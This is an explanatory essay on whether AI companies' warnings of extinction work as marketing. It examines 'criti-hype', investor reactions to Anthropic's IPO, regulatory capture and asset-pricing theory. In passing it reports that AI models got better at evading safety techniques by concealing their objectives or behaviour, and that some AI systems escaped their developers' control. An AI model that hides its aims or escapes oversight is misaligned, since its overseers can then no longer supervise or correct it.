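# Do Warnings of Technological Catastrophe Raise Developers' Perceived Power and Market Value?

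## What the claim says and where it came from

Several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say their technology could one day kill everyone, yet investors pay enormous sums for a share of those companies. Some critics think the warnings help attract that money, because saying that a product could end the human race implies that it is immensely powerful, and investors hope to buy that power. The best-known name for the idea is "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined in 2021, though he had other targets in mind. If the critics are right, readers have a reason to discount what AI companies say about danger, and journalists who repeat it are giving the companies free advertising.

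The clearest recent case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in IPO history. The risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing of Meta, Facebook's owner.

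Less than a month later, on November 19, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it. Its shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A valuation is what investors think a company is worth, based on its funding rounds while it is private and on its share price once it is listed.

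An Associated Press report published by Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), described the offering as going ahead "despite" public anxiety that the technology threatens lives and livelihoods. A believer in criti-hype would replace "despite" with "because of". Investors may also have ignored the warning and looked at the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A single rise in price is consistent with all three explanations.

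### Vinsel's essay

Vinsel teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In February 2021 he published an essay on the blogging site Medium, *You're Doing It Wrong*, about a habit he had noticed among some critics of new technology. Belshaw reproduces its central passages in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Entrepreneurs, start-ups' publicity offices and other boosters (Vinsel names Elon Musk) announce that AI, self-driving cars or blockchain will soon transform society, and they dwell on the benefits. These critics accept that the change will be extraordinary but replace the benefits with dangers. Vinsel wrote that it is as if they took the start-ups' press releases and covered them with "hellscapes".

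He defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The criticism feeds on hype because the critic accepts, without checking, the sellers' account of what the technology can do. It feeds hype because readers then hear that account repeated by someone who seems to have no reason to flatter the product.

Vinsel criticized journalists, authors and above all academics. He wrote that since at least the 1990s, university researchers had won large grants to study the social and moral aspects of one "emerging technology" after another, and that many of them had repeated or enlarged the industry's claims in the process. He called the worst of them "the professional concern trolls of technoculture". In this part of the essay, the critics receive the money, as research funding. That a warning enriches the company that makes the technology is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

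Vinsel drew on "wishful worries", a phrase the technology historian David Brock used in a 2019 essay for "problems that it would be nice to have". The science journalist John Horgan repeats some of Brock's examples in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*: how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives, or how they will protect their privacy in an age of telepathy. Worrying about privacy among telepaths assumes that telepathy is coming. Brock also complained that wishful worries draw attention away from "actual agonies", including ecological collapse, growing inequality and the rise of fascistic movements.

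Neither man thought technology was harmless. Vinsel wrote in the essay that he was not calling technology risk free. He objected to the dangers critics chose to warn about and to the credulity behind that choice. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he complained that researchers who publicly denounce the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, although few people use those inventions yet and they are not what is hurting people now.

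### How the charge moved from critics to companies

Some people already suspected that a technologist might warn of disaster in order to sell something. Horgan guessed, without evidence of motive, that Musk was "crazy-like-a-fox" and ranted about super-intelligent machines to market his own investments in AI. A Vice podcast that interviewed Vinsel about his essay introduced criti-hype with the remark that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". This goes further than the essay's main argument, in which most of the people issuing warnings were selling only their criticism.

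In the spring of 2023, two public statements brought AI companies themselves into the argument. In March, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in building more powerful systems, and in May industry leaders signed a warning of extinction. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI ethics, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, drew the same contrast as Brock in different terms, setting wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography against an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

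Such warnings became prominent again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as their makers intend, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would word it.

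Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, opened with the same oddity, an industry advertising that its product could wipe out humanity. Seymour said this was exactly what "criti-hype" meant and quoted Vinsel's definition in support. Three weeks later, Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for a British campaign against AI, redefined the term as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

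In Jones's definition, the speaker is the maker of the technology rather than, as in Vinsel's, an outsider repeating the maker's claims. Jones also adds a purpose, in the words "to promote". A critic could commit criti-hype in Vinsel's sense without meaning to promote the technology, but anyone who uses the word in Jones's sense accuses the speaker of that motive, whether or not there is evidence for it.

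### Four claims inside one word

People who say that AI warnings are marketing may be making any of four claims. The table defines each claim and gives an invented case in which only that claim is true. "Developer" means a company that builds the technology.

| Claim | What it asserts | A case in which it alone is true |
|---|---|---|
| Belief effect | A warning makes its audience think the technology more powerful than they did before. | An independent scientist reports, correctly, that a model can find flaws in banking software. The public had thought the model a toy. Investors knew already and buy nothing. |
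| Money effect | A warning raises investment in the technology's developers or their market value. | A sincere and accurate warning leads a government to require licences. Small rivals cannot afford them, so the big developers' shares rise, though nobody thinks the technology any stronger. |
| Intent claim | Developers issue warnings in order to get these effects. | A chief executive hopes that an accurate warning will impress the public and investors. Both shrug. |
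| Overclaim | The technology lacks the power that the warning attributes to it. | A researcher sincerely announces that a system is about to escape human control. The system can do nothing of the kind, and nobody believes the announcement. |

Critics choose different items from this list and don't always say which. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes one of the more careful selections in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. This is a claim about a belief effect that leads to a money effect. He takes no position on intent, calling the talk of doom part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He also allows that the risks may be real, so he doesn't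 need the overclaim.

Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. His case in Jacobin rests on the overclaim and on the idea that a machine able to destroy humanity looks worth a massive share of society's resources. Jones writes of "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and says there is no evidence for the danger, which commits him to both intent and overclaim. The headline of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also implies both, and goes on to say that the companies want this to fill their pockets.

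Separating the claims shows how often the two sides talk past each other. Coxon wrote of his warning, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was denying intent, which does not rebut Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still make a product look powerful. Conversely, proof that warnings raise share prices would not show why anyone issued them.

Anthropic's intent is hard to read from its prospectus. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the danger seriously, found that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down the danger "quite a lot", trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. That seems to weaken the intent claim, since a company that believed talk of extinction attracted investors would presumably use it most in the document it writes for them. Yet Mills, who was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public,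 found the same filing's warnings extreme, whereas Mowshowitz was judging them against the danger as he sees it.

### Who gives the warning

The intent claim is about developers, so it applies most strongly to executives. Amodei runs a company that has to raise money, which is easier if people believe its models are powerful. The claim applies almost as strongly to Hubinger, an employee whose statement Seymour treats as approved by the company. It is harder to apply to a departing employee such as Coxon. Hegave up his job, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though people who leave technology companies often keep shares in them.

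Independent scientists and authors have less to gain from a developer's success, and some want it to fail. The news site Zeteo paired Marx's essay with one by Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author who argued that the threat is real and that people must act on the warning signs at once. If his warning raised the developers' valuations, he would see that as a failure. The outside critics in Vinsel's essay have another motive, since they compete for grants and readers. When an open letter combines several of these groups, as the March 2023 letter did, no single motive explains all the signatures.

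The belief effect may well be stronger when speakers lose something by giving a warning, because it depends on the audience's trust and people tend to trust such warnings more. A researcher who resigns may therefore do more than a chief executive to convince the public of AI's power, and is much harder to accuse of salesmanship.

### Whether the warning is true

A warning is hype only if it exaggerates. A dynamite maker who says that dynamite can kill is describing it correctly, even if a few customers buy more as a result. Calling a warning "criti-hype" in Vinsel's sense therefore implies that it exaggerates what the technology can do, and a judgement that was fair for AI in 2021 may be a poor one now.

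Vinsel wrote in his 2021 essay that enthusiasm for AI was fading and cited talk of an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after inflated promises. That winter did not come. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code added to the company's own software in September 2026. According to prospectus passages that Nolan quotes, by October Anthropic's models were increasingly doing the company's research, including safety research, and attackers had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection.

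Jones says there is no evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. But a company whose models write most of its code and do a growing part of its research has part of that process running, and Mowshowitz reads completing the loop as Anthropic's core business plan. This does not mean the process will get out of hand, and extinction would take much more than programming skill. A critic can accept everything in the previous paragraph and still think the warnings of extinction are overstated.

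Seymour's reason is philosophical. He argues in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his view, researchers speak of a model's goals because doing so predicts its output, but people who issue the warnings then treat those goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. This argument weakens forecasts that deduce a machine's future behaviour from the goals people ascribe to it, but it has less force against behaviour already observed. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. A system that does this is hard to supervise, whether or not the cause is called a goal.

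Jones also argues that technology executives have been announcing imminent and unimaginable risks for years and that none has come to pass. Several of his examples are failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years, and show only that executives are poor forecasters in general. The warnings of mass unemployment and loss of control are more relevant, and a speaker who has named dates and missed them deserves less trust the next time. But Coxon's date is the end of the decade, and Hubinger's is some years after that. Hubinger also said only that the chance was above 10%, and ten uneventful years would not refute that forecast.

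## Arguments that warnings advertise power, and the replies

Critics who say that a company gains from warning of catastrophe have proposed five mechanisms for the gain. These work on different audiences, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

### Danger implies capability

In the simplest mechanism, people who hear that a system could do catastrophic harm assume that the same ability would be useful for ordinary paid work, so investors and customers offer more for the system. Serazio jokes that if AI can end civilization, it can surely deal with a few work emails.

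Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling", has suggested why investors might respond to them. In the PBS interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that people care a little less about a company's exact revenue when they think it may be producing the most powerful tool ever built. A warning would then be most valuable to a company whose revenue does not yet justify its valuation. The linguist Emily Bender doubts that the technology has the power claimed for it. She told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

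The argument is weakest where it infers capability from danger, because many dangerous products are merely faulty. To show how strangely AI companies behave, Newport's *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times essay of June 2026, asked readers to imagine Ford reporting that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about it. Nobody would conclude that Ford's trucks were exceptionally powerful, so the comparison also shows that only some dangers make a product look powerful. A warning that a model can break into a bank might attract buyers, but a warning that it invents drug doses would not.

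Some warnings of extinction do not describe an all-powerful machine. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis, cites research on people who might use AI to help make biological weapons. An AI tool could be good enough to help with that and still be far from superhuman.

Serazio's own research suggests that AI companies do not advertise danger to every audience. Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In some of them, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter or handles a eulogy. If companies thought warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably have used them in television commercials. If such warnings help companies sell anything, it is more likely to be shares.

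Warnings usually contain news about what a model can do, so it is hard to tell whether the danger itself makes readers more impressed. An experimenter could give one group of readers a plain account of a model's abilities and another group the same account with the danger spelled out. If both groups were equally impressed, the company could have got the same benefit from an ordinary product announcement.

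### A confession sounds more honest than a boast

Buyers do not expect a company to say that its own product is dangerous, so they may assume it would do so only if the danger were real. They may then believe the whole warning, including what it says about the product's power, although they would discount ordinary praise from the same company. The effect is likely to be weaker if buyers suspect that the warning is meant to impress them, as interviewers often do when a job applicant confesses to working too hard.

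Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a similar effect in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's training, failures and safety breaches. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, though they resemble legally required disclosures such as the side effects listed in a drug commercial. The magazine suggests that a frightening card may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is a story from OpenAI's card for GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have retold. The card left out the human prompts and interventions, which made the model seem more independent than it was.

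Defenders of the companies see the same surprising warnings as a sign of sincerity. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries typically minimised the risks of what they sold, and a company that publicises its own risks has given up that profitable practice.

These two readings predict different behaviour when employees want to raise concerns themselves. A company that valued frightening warnings would have little reason to stop its staff from giving them. But in July 2024, according to a Washington Post report cited by Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI wanted fewer such warnings, or at least wanted to control who gave them.

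The mechanism works only on people who think that admitting the danger hurts the company. Anyone who has read that warnings of doom are a sales pitch no longer thinks so, which means critics weaken the effect by describing it. To test this, researchers could attribute the same warning to a company, its rival and a university scientist, and remind some readers that the company was about to sell shares. If the reminder changed nothing, the warning probably didn't persuade people by seeming like a confession.

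### The race that nobody can leave

Seymour asks in Jacobin why people keep building something that they think has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He answers that "the risk is the justification". According to this reasoning, advanced AI could be catastrophic and someone will build it regardless, so it would be better if careful people built it first. To do so, they need as many chips and engineers as their least careful competitor, and therefore enormous sums of money. Seymour writes that this kind of fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

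The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* applied the argument to rival countries in May 2026. Saying that China is catching up expresses a geopolitical worry, it argued, but also "makes the next funding round feel patriotic". Three years earlier, an editorial in *Nature* had made a similar case. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, doomsday stories drive nations to compete, and the competition encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation.

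Newport most dislikes the companies' air of helplessness. He told PBS that they pose as reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology, like virologists watching COVID-19 spread across the country, when they are building specific products under specific business plans. His main example is *When A.I. Builds Itself*, a report that Anthropic published in June 2026 about systems that might design their own successors. As Newport reads the report, Anthropic favoured slowing down "if it were possible", but suggested that it would have no choice but to continue while the least cautious developers pressed ahead.

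However, danger is a reason to invest only if investors believe that someone will build the technology regardless. Otherwise it is a reason to stop. The AI researcher David Krueger made this point to a committee of Canada's House of Commons, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He said that the chief executives are scared of what they are building and would like something to defuse the race, but generally believe that nothing can. He thought they were mistaken, because governments could cut off the supply of computer chips that the race depends on. Krueger's warning is as alarming as any company's, but it would deter an investor who accepted it.

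Some developers have also begun to ask for a slowdown. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Amodei's recent proposal to "pace the frontier", meaning that companies should coordinate to slow AI progress. The race argument recommends the opposite. A critic can reply that a call for coordination does not constrain a developer until others agree to it. Stronger evidence would be how the developer responds when offered a binding limit, and whether it raises money in the meantime by promising to go faster.

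### The responsible guardian

A company that describes a danger in detail shows that it understands the danger, and listeners may conclude that it is the right company to handle it. The New Republic calls the claim to be the responsible developer a "competitive moat", business slang for something that keeps rivals from taking a company's customers. Warnings may also help with hiring. Newport told PBS that many of the best engineers live in a San Francisco culture where talk of a digital end times is common, so a company can recruit them by talking about it too.

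The same reputation could also shape the law. Officials who think AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms might let only a few trusted ones build it, or write rules so expensive to follow that small rivals give up. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that serves the companies it should restrain. According to Newport, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for this purpose. Alexander rejects the charge but considers it the most popular explanation for why AI companies talk about danger.

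Other critics say that the companies want to regulate themselves, which is a different aim from seeking laws strict enough to shut out competitors. California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed binding safety rules on developers of the largest models, bears on both claims. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Swoboda and colleagues report that he objected partly because the bill concentrated on the biggest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove equally disruptive. A company hoping for rules that would fall mainly on small competitors had no reason to like this bill, so opposing it does not rule out that aim. But OpenAI, whose leaders had warned of extinction, fought a law meant to prevent catastrophes, which fits the charge of wanting self-regulation better than the charge of using fear to bring in strict rules.

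A warning may also hurt the company that issues it, because officials may believe it and act against the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could do severe damage. In June it released a version with added safeguards. The Trump administration, citing national security, then placed the company's new models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Newport, who thinks Anthropic exaggerated how exceptional the model was, told PBS that the company got what it was asking for.

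Fortune (2026) described Washington's response to Coxon's resignation as immediate and bipartisan. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within roughly 48 hours. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products a good start and suggested that Congress might act next. Swoboda and colleagues had predicted this sort of reaction. They argued that talk of future catastrophe would be a risky way for companies to avoid regulation because it would make the public and lawmakers more worried about AI in general.

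The specific rules a company requests are the best evidence of whether it is seeking regulatory capture. A licence with a high fixed cost protects large developers unless it exempts small ones. A company that supports limits on its own largest models is hard to accuse of capture, unless it has reason to think its rivals will find those limits harder to meet.

### Distant danger and present harm

The fifth mechanism is distraction, which works even if readers find the story of extinction absurd. Public attention is limited, so attention to extinction leaves less for pollution, working conditions and biased software. Officials then feel less pressure to deal with those problems, and the companies save the money they would have spent fixing them. According to Tech Policy Lab, Bender told the BBC that the companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention from environmental destruction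 and the exploitation of labour. Marx also sees the environmental threat as the greater one.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how this complaint divides researchers. Those who study present harms object that talk of extinction "hijacks" the conversation, takes money and regulators' time, and helps companies recruit. Some who study extinction deny that this imbalance of resources exists. Yet the two groups support many of the same policies, and both think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously.

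Swoboda and colleagues set the complaint out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives come to dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation;
- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. The analysis covers whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it occurred.

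On investment, it accepts that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and the faster development then made more people worry. On politics, it notes that Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill about catastrophes, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Attention also need not be fixed, since a scare about one risk may lead people to look into others.

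This shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it does not prove the opposite. The analysis relies on a handful of examples from before 2025 and did not measure what would have happened without the warnings. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter, although that is no reason to think the reasoning wrong. The analysis also allows that some distraction is possible, since a measure that helps with present harms, such as cleaning bias out of training data, may do little about extinction. Its account of ChatGPT can be tested, because if it is right, money should have followed new products more closely than new warnings. Distraction can be tested by checking whether news coverage and legislation on present harms shrink when talk of extinction grows. Psychologists have also tested whether one worry displaces the other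 in readers.

Some writers on the left reject the choice between present harms and future risks. The journalist Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), agrees with Bender that the urgent damage is happening now. The article argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, so the exaggeration causes present harm directly rather than by distracting people. The journalist Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing them will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. A reader persuaded by this argument would want more control over the companies today.

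### If doom sells, why doesn't everyone sell it?

Lovely also examined whether technology executives behave as if fear were good for business. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, he reviewed their leaders' public statements about AI and extinction. Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI emerging. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. His company makes most of the chips used to train large models and has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other.

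Other defenders generalize this argument. Any company can copy a rival's warnings of catastrophe for free. If such warnings raised money, every developer would have adopted them by now, but Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have not.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole industry has conspired to spread fear, but a weaker one to someone who thinks fear is profitable for only a few companies. A reputation as the responsible developer is valuable mainly because competitors lack it. Microsoft has long-standing customers to reassure. Nvidia profits whichever developer attracts the investment, because developers spend so much of it on chips. A young company that must raise billions before it can earn them might gain from a message that would only hurt the others.

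A change of tone within one company is more revealing than a comparison between different kinds of business. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a September 2024 essay, when OpenAI was a large commercial business, he did not mention extinction, and the only drawback he named was disruption in the labour market.

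Newport noticed a similar retreat in what executives said about jobs. He told PBS that they had predicted the end of white-collar work for months, then reversed themselves in the spring of 2026, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about going public. Altman said he had been wrong. Amodei said he had meant parts of jobs, not whole ones. On this account, executives about to sell shares thought a frightening forecast would hurt them. But Newport adds that they soon began warning about self-improving AI instead, which does not fit this pattern. He calls the behaviour "pretty erratic" and doubts there is a grand plan behind it.

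### Older than the companies

One reply to the claim that AI companies invented the danger to sell AI is that people described it before there was anything to sell. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could repeatedly improve its own intelligence. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. Alexander points out that OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then and that Amodei did not work in technology. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian committee that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

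People with no company to promote also give these warnings. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI, with Yann LeCun, who is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a stronger one. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

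The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks that outsiders' warnings have enriched AI companies. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, wrote that whenever the "doomers" scream that AI is going to kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He doesn't claim that the warnings are intended to attract money, and the effect he describes is possible. But his only evidence is that investment followed the warnings. The New Republic relied on the same kind of evidence when it called it no coincidence that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Investment and warnings have both grown since 2022, and ChatGPT could account for both.

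The age of the warnings shows that companies did not invent the idea, but a company can still advertise with it, even sincerely. If investors prefer founders who believe they are building the most important technology in history, sincere believers will end up running the best-funded laboratories even if none of them planned it. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) make a parallel point about words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination", which have a narrow technical meaning and a more impressive everyday one. They argue that such language can work strategically even when the speaker honestly intends only one meaning, because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward its use.

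In his New York Times essay, Newport argued that the companies are at fault whether or not their warnings are sincere. Either they believe the warnings and should stop at once and lobby to make the others stop, or they don't and are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders. He called both "monstrous". His argument leaves out people who sincerely believe in the danger but also believe that stopping alone would hand the technology to someone worse. They may be mistaken, or may find the belief convenient, but they are not lying. Newport has since moved away from the cynical explanation. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, he reported that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he thought that a commitment to futurist ideas explained much of the companies' irresponsible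 behaviour.

### From the speaker's profit to the truth of the statement

A claim is not false just because the person making it profits when people believe it, though readers of this debate can easily make that inference. A locksmith who says that a door is easy to force would like to sell a new lock, but he may be right, and the householder has to examine the door to find out.

A related inference is sound. If someone would have made a statement whether or not it was true, hearing it is weak evidence that it is true. In probability theory, the listener multiplies the initial odds that the statement is true by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false.

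Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader then hears a warning from a person who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The warning is 9 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become even and the reader should now put the chance at 50%. A company that profits from warnings might give this one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the reader should move to about 14%. If the company would issue the warning equally often in either case, the reader should stay at 10%.

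The profit motive therefore moves the reader back towards the original estimate, but not below it. The estimate would fall below that level only if the company were more likely to warn of false dangers than of real ones. By the same arithmetic, a resignation that requires sacrifice is stronger evidence than a press release.

The discount for self-interest applies to reassurance as well. Huang sells the chips and LeCun runs an AI company, so their calm is no better evidence than Amodei's alarm, and may be worse if their customers prefer calm. Marcus accepts that people at OpenAI and Anthropic mean what they say, but replies that technical skill does not make them experts in how wars work or how a whole species might die. Newport argues that the laboratories cannot build superintelligence, and calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch". Newport is at least addressing the technology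 rather than the developers' motives, though the automation of Anthropic's own research makes this view harder to maintain.

Evidence that does not rest on a developer's predictions avoids much of the difficulty. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) bases its case for taking the danger seriously largely on incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and on an outside investigation of one of them. The developer had invited the investigators, so they were not fully independent. But they had a record of what the systems had done, and other people can check such a record in a way not yet possible for a forecast of extinction.

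## What economic theory predicts a warning will do to a company's value

Under the standard theory of asset prices, a warning that a company's product might kill everyone could make investors pay more or less for the company, depending on what else the warning leads them to believe. Critics who say that doom sells assume that investors will pay more.

### A weighted sum of possible futures

An investor can value a company by listing the futures it might have and estimating what it would be worth in each. The company's value today is the sum of those estimates, each multiplied by the probability of that future. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical AI developer, using invented numbers.

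| Future | Company's worth | Probability before the warning | After news of power | After news of danger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product flops | $0.2 trillion | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| It becomes a useful tool | $1 trillion | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| It transforms the economy | $10 trillion | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| It causes human extinction | 0 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| **Value today** | | **$1.05 trillion** | **$1.53 trillion** | **$0.85 trillion** |

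Before the warning, the sum is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or $1.05 trillion. Almost half of it comes from the transformed economy, which investors think has a one-in-twenty chance. The company then announces that its next model might escape human control. Investors who had doubted that the model was any good conclude that a flop is less likely. They move five points of probability from the flop to the transformed economy and another five to extinction. The company's value rises by 46%, even though these investors now see a one-in-twenty chance of extinction.

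Other investors already knew how powerful the model was. They learn from the warning only that it is harder to control than they had thought, so they move two percentage points of probability from the transformed economy to extinction. The company's value falls by 19%.

Shareholders lose very little when probability shifts from a flop to extinction. The company is worth $0.2 trillion in a flop, so each percentage point shifted costs them $2 billion. A point shifted from the transformed economy to extinction costs them $100 billion. In this example, a warning can raise the company's value only if investors learn something new from it about the technology's power. The effect on market value therefore depends on changing the beliefs of investors, who may follow AI much more closely than the public does.

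### Why extinction differs from other losses

Fear of extinction gives investors no reason to demand a higher return from shares than from bonds. Extinction would leave no investors alive, and, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the return on both shares and bonds would be −100%. Shares also become worthless when a company goes bankrupt, but the shareholder survives, poorer, and would have done better with a government bond. Investors therefore usually want a higher expected return before they will hold shares that might fail when they can least afford the loss. Economists call such a risk a priced risk.

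Andrews and Farboodi (2026) formalize this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* An asset's price is its average payoff across possible futures, with each future weighted by how much an extra dollar would matter to investors in it. A dollar matters more in a slump than in a boom, so payoffs in a slump get more weight, and payoffs after extinction get none. The probability of extinction therefore cancels out when an investor compares two assets that pay on the same date. If the chance that humanity survives until 2040 fell from 100% to 90% and nothing else changed, a claim on an AI developer's 2040 profits and a claim on a supermarket's would both lose 10% of their value.

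The invented developer lost more than that because its investors took both percentage points of extinction risk from the probability of the best future. If they had reduced the probabilities of all three non-extinction futures proportionally, its value would have fallen by 2% instead of 19%. A warning of extinction hurts AI shares more than other shares only if investors think extinction would come from the same success that would have made them rich.

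An extremely good outcome can have the same effect on the weights. In an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi called the two extremes "doom" and "bliss". If AI gave everyone everything they wanted, another dividend would be worth nothing to its owner. The $10 trillion in the table is therefore worth most to shareholders if the transformation leaves them still wanting things that money can buy.

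An engineered pandemic or an attack on the banking system would leave investors alive but short of money, so a bond that still paid would be especially valuable to them. Andrews and Farboodi note that this kind of risk can raise the price of safe assets. A company that warns of cyberattacks may therefore lead investors to buy government bonds, which a warning of extinction would give them no reason to do.

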